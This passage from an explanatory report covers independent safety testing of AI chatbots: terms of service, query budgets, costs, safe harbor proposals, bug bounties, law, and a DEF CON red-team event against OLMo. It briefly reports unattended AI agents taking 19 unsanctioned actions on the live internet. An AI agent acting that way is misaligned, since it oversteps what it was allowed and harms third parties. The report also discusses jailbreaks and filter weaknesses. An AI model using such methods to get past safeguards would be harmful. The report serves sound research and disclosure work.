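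Testers who type by hand avoid that rule, but the others still apply to them. The terms also forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which could cover a person who talks ChatGPT into a dangerous answer in ten messages. So a tester who scripts only innocent questions and one who types attacks by hand may both break the contract.

The terms also prohibit users from bypassing rate limits. They set no maximum number of accounts per person, but opening a second account to continue after the first reaches its limit would be hard to defend. Users must also register with "accurate and complete information", so an adult who registers as a 13-year-old breaks the terms by doing so.

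OpenAI can suspend or delete the account of anyone who breaks these rules, and the user can appeal. If a third party makes a claim against OpenAI because of how an organisation used the service, the organisation must cover the cost as far as the law allows. This could matter to a small charity that publishes a test naming a real person.

A separate contract covers the API. A June 2025 copy bars OpenAI's business customers from extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services". An undated version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* makes the exception for "the APIs". Ordinary scripted testing through the API therefore seems to be allowed, though the June 2025 copy also forbids bypassing rate limits. OpenAI (2023) had already made this distinction in its terms of 14 March 2023, which banned automated extraction "except as permitted through the API".

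The *Business Terms* also allow a tester to train a classifier on OpenAI's answers, such as one that recognises harmful replies, but not to distribute or sell it. Another researcher who wanted to check the failure rate she reported might then have to build a new classifier, which would make different mistakes.

OpenAI's rules therefore allow automated testing mainly through the API, where the system is least like the public product. Testers can measure a failure rate precisely there, but the terms limit them to typing prompts by hand on ChatGPT's website.

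She can combine the two by running the large test through the API and typing a random 200 of the conversations into the website. At five minutes each, that takes about 17 hours. If 10% of the API conversations fail and 15% of the typed ones do, the website's rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so she has some evidence that the website does worse than the API. The sample is too small for rare failures. At a failure rate of 1%, she would expect only two failures in 200 conversations and could not tell whether the website differed from the API.

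### How long a capped study takes

Suppose a provider lets the tester run a script on its website but limits her to the pace Wang and colleagues chose for themselves, equivalent to 1,200 messages a day. Her 10,000 conversations contain 50,000 messages, so one account would have to run continuously for about 42 days.

Her sample size now depends on how long she can wait. If she finds no failures, the rule of three gives:

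upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 × messages per conversation ÷ (messages allowed per day × days)

After one day of five-message conversations, the limit is 3 × 5 ÷ 1,200, or 1.25%. After a week it is about 0.18%. To reach 0.01%, she would have to run the script for 125 days, by which time the provider may have replaced the model.

Single-message conversations would be five times as quick, but they wouldn't reveal failures that appear only after some persuasion. A tester with a low usage limit has to choose between many short conversations and fewer long ones, and the long ones are usually better if she is worried about a persistent user.

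A provider may update the chatbot during a slow test. If a researcher goes through her list of prompts in order and the update comes halfway, the second half may look safer only because a newer version answered those prompts. Shuffling the list first spreads every kind of prompt across both versions. She should also record the date of each conversation so that she can look for a sudden change.

### What 10,000 conversations cost

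Through the API, the tester pays for longer conversations twice over, because her software normally has to send the earlier messages again with each new one. If every question has q tokens, every answer has a tokens and there are t turns:

input tokens per conversation = q × t(t + 1) ÷ 2 + a × t(t − 1) ÷ 2

output tokens per conversation = a × t

With 100-token questions, 400-token answers and five turns, each conversation uses 5,500 input and 2,000 output tokens. Ten thousand conversations use 55 million and 20 million. The table gives the cost at the Claude Fable 5.2 prices in the first section, before any discount for repeated text:

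| Turns per conversation | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 million | 20 million | $1,240 |
| 10 | 235 million | 40 million | $3,480 |
| 50 | 6.2 billion | 200 million | $57,400 |

A conversation with ten times as many turns costs about 46 times as much. Some of the biology experts in Faculty's trial held 50-message conversations by hand, and running conversations that long at scale would exceed many academic budgets.

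Holding short conversations by hand costs far more than automating them. At five minutes per five-turn conversation, one person would need 833 hours, or almost 21 working weeks, to complete 10,000. At $25 an hour, that is about $20,800 in wages, nearly 17 times the API bill. Automation saves less if people have to read the transcripts.

If the tester uses a chat subscription instead, she pays a fixed fee and the provider pays for any extra computing. That cost hardly matters to a large provider. Her 50,000 messages are one-sixtieth of the number Anthropic says Alibaba sent on its busiest day.

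Her effect on the provider's statistics could be more serious. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a month, and 20,000 of them contain real requests for help with a particular weapon. A test that adds 10,000 such requests increases total traffic by only 0.001%, but the provider would see a 50% jump in one of its most worrying categories and might move staff away from real cases to investigate. A list of her accounts would let the provider correct the figures afterwards, but any staff time spent investigating would still be lost.

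### When a small business pays for the test

A test is much harder for the furniture shop to afford. Its chatbot sends the model the shop's instructions with every message, and if these are 2,000 tokens long, the test uses another 100 million input tokens. At the same prices, the total cost rises from $1,240 to $2,040, or about 20 cents per conversation.

If the shop usually has 1,000 conversations of the same length a month, it pays $204 a month, and the test would cost as much as ten months of ordinary use. Most shops would choose a cheaper model, but the ratio would be the same.

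The shop's records would also become useless for a while. If 20 customers a month normally haggle, they account for 2% of conversations. Adding 10,000 test conversations about discounts in one month would raise the share about discounts to 91%, and an owner who didn't know about the test might mistake them for real customers and change the price list.

Speed also matters more here. If the shop's supplier allows 60 requests a minute and the script uses 55, real customers have to share the other five, and some will get an error message instead of a table.

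Small businesses can also pay for copying campaigns. According to Anthropic, proxy services often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies and individuals. The thief's requests then appear under the victim's name, so the victim may be billed for them and suspected of making them.

A small business's chatbot has one advantage over ChatGPT for testers. If the owner agrees to share the chatbot's instructions, the tester can add them to her own API requests and run all 10,000 conversations at her own expense. She would still need to check a few on the website.

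If the tester asks for the instructions first, the owner could improve them before handing them over. To guard against this, the tester could type ten conversations on the website before asking, which would cost the shop about $2.

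## Safe harbor proposals and the limits researchers accept

Researchers who want to test ChatGPT or Claude usually don't have the provider's specific agreement, only its terms of service, which forbid many kinds of testing and let the provider close their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to offer two protections to researchers who follow agreed rules. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection, according to the Stanford HAI policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

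### Suspended accounts and research nobody did

Longpre and his 22 co-authors drew on their own experience and on informal discussions with colleagues. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

Their fullest example is Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who had helped show that Midjourney's image generator copied existing pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked payment cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. In its terms at the time, Midjourney warned users whose copyright infringement cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

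Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers wait for somebody else to go first and then copy what that person did. Some choose milder subjects than they would like, or share their results only with close contacts. The sample excludes people who were too worried to start this kind of research, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show how many there were.

OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, according to the same paper, so some researchers may have feared suspension more than they needed to. But loose enforcement does little to reassure researchers who need the same account for all their other work. When the team emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy exempted research, nobody replied.

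### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

Under the proposed legal safe harbor, a company would waive the parts of its terms that forbid the research and would not bring claims under US anti-hacking or copyright-protection law. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues take their definition of "good faith" from the US Justice Department. Under it, researchers must test in order to find or fix a flaw, design their tests to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Longpre and colleagues extend the definition from security flaws to any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids. They also insist that the company should not make the final decision on who meets it.

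A technical safe harbor is harder to operate, because the company has to decide what to do about an account while the test is still running. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities, nonprofits or public bodies could approve researchers in advance, give them traceable API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as such a go-between for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Their alternative proposal is that the company could make its own decisions but offer an appeal with published criteria, a deadline of perhaps 30 days and, ideally, an independent reviewer.

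Under a proposal set out in an appendix, researchers would register their names, API keys, topics and timetable before starting. If the company's software flagged an account, staff would look it up in the register and check whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, whether their messages matched their plan, and whether they had broken the disclosure rules. Staff could still suspend unregistered accounts.

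In return for safe harbor, researchers must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a flaw exposes other people's data, they must stop testing, report it at once and delete every copy. Nasr and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing, but the rule on personal data would have required them to stop when they found the first stranger's phone number. They could then have shown that ChatGPT leaked personal details, but not measured how often.

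### What companies have adopted

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, allowed deliberate attacks on its API if the tester reported any harmful output immediately. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research and kept sole discretion over what counted as good faith. In February 2025, Stanford HAI still described no major developer as offering comprehensive protection.

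In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for reporting security flaws, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise for its clients. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to exempt that research from conflicting terms "on a limited basis". HackerOne's help page lists several works that support the idea, including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* and *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a policy memo to the US government by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024).

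The statement covers the legal half of the 2024 proposal much better than the technical half. It contains no explicit promise not to suspend researchers and no right of appeal, though a researcher could argue that the exemption should also prevent a suspension. In its guidance, the company advises clients not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith and not to withdraw protection retroactively.

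The statement also excludes copying a model to create a competing product, so it would not protect the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described. It applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the furniture shop adopted it, a tester could safely attack the shop's instructions and filters, but the company that supplies the model would not have promised her anything.

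Companies can choose whether to adopt HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research, and the launch announcement (HackerOne, 2026) names none that have. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment for *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Anthropic uses HackerOne, and a May 2026 record of a reporting program it had closed (Anthropic, 2026) lists HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research as adopted but leaves the entry for the AI version blank. The record does not show whether the program that replaced it has adopted either safe harbor.

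Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) contains a safe harbor but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". It still invites people to email reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. A researcher may therefore report a jailbreak to Anthropic without any promise of protection for the testing that uncovered it.

Anthropic's separate scheme for selected researchers, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, here one that works across a wide range of questions about biological threats. Accepted applicants get free access to a test version with the same safeguards as the company's latest model. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

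OpenAI also splits its bounties between public and private programs. The public program, announced in March (OpenAI, 2026), pays for safety flaws such as hijacked AI agents but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI handles those in occasional private programs such as the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), in which a non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, reply and finding.

None of these published rules sets a maximum number of queries. Anthropic's disclosure policy comes closest, with a ban on "tools that generate substantial amounts of traffic", but it doesn't define "substantial". A researcher planning 10,000 conversations cannot tell whether the policy allows them. In practice, her limit is whatever cap the provider puts on her account.

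### What the law protects

Companies make all these promises voluntarily, although they may find it hard to go back on one once a researcher has relied on it. The law binds everyone, but little of it covers chatbots.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US anti-hacking law, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to look for discrimination. A federal trial judge held that breaking the websites' terms in this way would not be a crime under the Act.

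The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) binds other courts, unlike a trial judge's ruling. A police officer had taken money to search a licence plate database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. It did not decide whether a contract alone can make access unauthorized.

After these rulings, a person who types rude or dangerous questions into a chatbot from her own account is probably not hacking, even if the terms of service forbid such questions, though she may still be breaking a contract. Someone who uses a stolen API key is in a much weaker legal position.

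The Justice Department's 2022 policy tells federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It does not stop companies from suing, and the department can change it. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A chatbot that helps a teenager hide an eating disorder has failed badly, but a prosecutor might not consider that failure a security flaw.

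The EU's AI Act places duties on developers instead of protecting volunteers. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must describe their adversarial testing to the authorities, and the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The EU's code of practice for such models, published in July 2025, is closer to a safe harbor because companies that choose to sign it promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet conditions on matters such as privacy and disclosure.

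Longpre and colleagues point out that their proposed legal safe harbor would protect researchers only from civil claims, and that generating some kinds of images is illegal whatever the reason. A company cannot authorize researchers to break those laws. In the UK, this meant that outsiders could not lawfully check whether a model would produce sexual images of children. In November 2025, the government proposed a law that would allow authorized testers to do so, but the test would remain illegal for everyone else.

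### Two hundred reports at DEF CON

Even when a model's owner fully consents to a test, people can still disagree about what counts as a finding. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, where the Allen Institute for AI invited people to attack its open model, OLMo. Over two days in August 2024, 495 participants produced 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

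To win, a participant had to show that OLMo did not live up to its documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with ambitious claims. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because they gave only one example of a known kind of failure. Every language model fails sometimes, so the judges wanted evidence of a pattern.

One security engineer kept submitting single prompts that produced harmful answers and was annoyed when the judges refused them. On the first day, the judges introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt and offered $500 for a systematic failure. This kept him interested, but it also gave people a reason to mass-produce jailbreaks, and 200 of them at $50 each would have used up the prize pool. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying for single jailbreaks.

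The engineer was annoyed again, but after several discussions he learned to build a systematic case. He won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. His total was $2,350, so the other $350 would be seven of the small prizes. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without them.

Another participant, a policy researcher, found a flaw without tricking the model. The documentation implied that OLMo was suitable for legal advice, and OLMo readily gave it, including incorrect and invented answers. The organisers changed the documentation to rule out this use. This was the remedy the competition was designed to produce, but it did not change how the model behaved.

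Requiring testers to show a pattern made their reports more informative. The software recorded every prompt and reply, so nobody could present ten failures and hide 50,000 successes, as some suspected the New York Times of doing with its examples. The judges' spot checks also found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. Most of the successful reports came from testers using an ordinary chat window, so showing a pattern doesn't necessarily require a script.

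But the judges might have missed an important problem if they had considered only reports that proved a pattern by themselves. While processing the submissions, they discovered that OLMo's safety filter was set up more permissively than they had expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Many of the reports reflected this one problem. A jailbreak that looks like a fluke to the person who finds it may be part of a pattern that only someone with access to all 200 reports can see.

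The standard also suits some failures better than others. GAO obtained one attack plan from each of four chatbots. Each plan would have earned at most $50 under the rules on DEF CON's first afternoon, and perhaps nothing by the next morning. A company needs to know about an attack plan even if it appears only once, so a reporting program should have a fast route for severe single failures and require a pattern only for the others.

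People have to apply whichever standard a company chooses. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review, and some decisions required legal or chemical knowledge. Reviewing 200 reports at 30 minutes each would take 100 hours. A script could produce that many reports in a morning, so testers have reason to group similar failures into one report.

### How much evidence to collect

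Companies' rules place conflicting demands on testers. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic expects researchers to exploit a security flaw no further than is "minimally required" to prove it exists. To report a hijacked agent to OpenAI, a researcher must show that the attack works at least 50% of the time, which requires repeated attempts.

Checking whether an attack meets OpenAI's 50% success threshold takes few attempts. An attack that worked half the time would succeed five times in a row with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%, so five straight successes are fairly good evidence that the true rate is above 50%. But the threshold excludes attacks that succeed less often and could still affect many people.

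For lower rates, the tester needs a stopping rule, which she should write down before she starts. Suppose she decides to stop at the tenth half-price offer. Because her run always ends on a failure, dividing failures by conversations gives a slightly inflated rate. Statisticians correct this by leaving out the last conversation:

estimated failure rate = (failures − 1) ÷ (conversations − 1)

If the tenth failure comes in conversation 901, the estimate is 9 ÷ 900, or 1%, and the true rate is probably between about 0.5% and 1.9%. That may be enough for the shop's owner, and it takes less than a tenth of the 10,000 conversations in the original test. If she stops at the first failure, the formula gives zero, which is useless as an estimate, so she should report only that the failure can occur.

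She also needs to set a maximum number of conversations, in case she never sees a tenth failure. If a failure is rare and could hurt somebody, she might stop after the first one and ask the provider to count how often it happens.

### Where researchers draw the line

Company policies and published studies give some guidance on the remaining limits. The rules in the table come from different settings, and several were written for security research, so applying them to chatbots is partly a matter of judgement:

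| Limit | When it applies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use only your own accounts | Always | Anthropic's disclosure policy |
| Avoid real people's data, and stop if it appears | Always | Longpre and colleagues |
| Make no illegal material | Always | Inference from the limits of a civil safe harbor |
| Report flaws to the provider | Always | Longpre and colleagues |
| Record every attempt | Always, and by software in large tests | McGregor and colleagues |
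| Set a query budget | More important as volume grows | Inference |
| Send messages slowly | Scripted tests | Wang and colleagues' practice, and Anthropic's ban on heavy traffic |
| Decide in advance when to stop | More important as volume grows | Inference from Anthropic's "minimally required" rule |
| Have people check a sample of the results | Whenever software does the scoring | Inference from the spot checks by McGregor and colleagues |
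| Store harmful outputs securely and delete them when possible | More important as volume grows | Inference |
| Tell the provider beforehand | Large tests that need not be covert | Longpre and colleagues' registration scheme |
| Contain side effects | Whenever the chatbot or the tester's software can act | Inference |

A person typing ten messages will meet most of the volume-related limits without trying, because she reads every reply, keeps a manageable amount of unpleasant text and stops when she gets tired. A script has none of these limits by default, so the tester has to build them in.

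Secure storage matters more when probing is automated. Ten harmful answers in a password-protected file pose little danger, but a script that runs for a week may leave thousands on a shared server, sorted by how well they worked, where they would be useful to an attacker. Anthropic forbids security researchers to retain any data they collect, although a study of failure rates has to keep some evidence for others to check. The researcher can keep the scores and a small encrypted sample, and delete the rest after the disclosure period.

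The limit on side effects matters more as chatbots become able to act. If the furniture shop's chatbot can take orders, a tester typing by hand will see the first confirmation for a half-price table and cancel the order. A script that accepts every offer might order 100 tables overnight, and the warehouse could start packing them before the tester notices.

The tester's own software can also cause trouble if it is an AI agent that chooses its next step. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that unattended agent tests had led to 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. A fixed list of prompts would not have led to such actions. An agent needs firmer limits, such as permission to contact only the website being tested, no payment card, and a cap on how many actions it can take before a person checks the log. Someone should also be on hand while it runs.

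### Could attackers hide behind the promise?

A legal safe harbor would probably help attackers very little. Someone planning a bombing is unlikely to be deterred by the risk of a lawsuit for breach of contract. Longpre and colleagues argue that a malicious user could not successfully claim the protection afterwards, because it depends on the researcher's conduct.

A technical safe harbor carries more risk, because an attacker gets the chatbot's answer before anyone reviews the account. Reinstating an honest researcher's account repairs most of the harm of suspending it, but a dishonest user who is suspended keeps what they have already copied. While investigating copying, Anthropic also found fraudsters exploiting security research programs, so a registration form alone is weak evidence of good intentions.

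A company can avoid much of this risk by promising not to ban a researcher's account without also promising to answer her questions. It can leave every filter on for a registered researcher and agree only not to close her account when she repeatedly triggers them. The filters are often what she wants to test. Anthropic's bounty works roughly this way, because participants attack a copy of the system with the live safeguards in place. Researchers who need the filters off should face much closer checks.

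Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits of wider testing outweigh the risk of misuse, but they accept that others may disagree and call for more evidence. Companies could supply some by publishing how many registered researchers they later found to be impostors.

### Who gets approved

Approval schemes can also favor researchers the company likes. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to join its programs, and that applicants without connections sometimes got no reply. This is hearsay from a group with an interest in wider access, but it is plausible, because a company has little reason to help someone who is likely to embarrass it.

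OpenAI invites people from its "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" to its biology bounty and also considers new applicants. Careful selection makes sense when the subject is biological weapons. The program's non-disclosure agreement is more troubling, because if only approved people can test safely and none of them can publish freely, the public learns about failures mainly when the company chooses to mention them.

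Letting universities approve testers would reduce a company's influence, unless the company chose the universities. It would also exclude some testers who lack academic ties. One of the criteria in Longpre and colleagues' appendix is affiliation with a recognised academic or research institution. Southen, the artist whose suspensions are their main example, might not have met it, and neither might CNN or a small campaign group. An appeals process that judges testers by what they did, regardless of employer, would be fairer to such people, but they could use it only after losing their accounts.

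### Telling the company first

Registration makes covert testing difficult. A company that knows a researcher's API key and topic could treat her more carefully than other users, perhaps without meaning to. GAO didn't warn the companies, which is partly why it got a realistic picture of what someone with an ordinary paid account could obtain.

Researchers in the public programs already identify themselves. Anthropic's bug bounty rules require participants to create accounts with a HackerOne email address, which helps staff recognise their traffic. This is useful when the aim is to fix flaws, but identification would defeat the purpose of a study of whether a company notices suspicious accounts.

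Testers could preserve some secrecy by registering with a university instead of the company. The university would hold the test plan and account names, and could vouch for the tester if the company suspended an account. The tester would have to use ordinary accounts, since a special research key would identify her as a tester. The company would have to agree to the arrangement in general without knowing about each test.

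Researchers could also measure how much notifying the company affects a test's results. A researcher could send the same 500 prompts from a registered account and from an ordinary one, in fresh chats during the same week. If the chatbot failed in 5% of the registered conversations and 10% of the others, the difference of 5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Equal rates would suggest that researchers can announce that kind of test without changing the results.

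For most tests of ordinary behaviour, telling the company in advance probably does little harm, and it spares staff a false alarm. Secrecy is easier to justify when the test concerns the company's vigilance, or when the company has a strong motive to prepare. Even then, a tester can tell the company as soon as she has finished and give it time to fix what she found.
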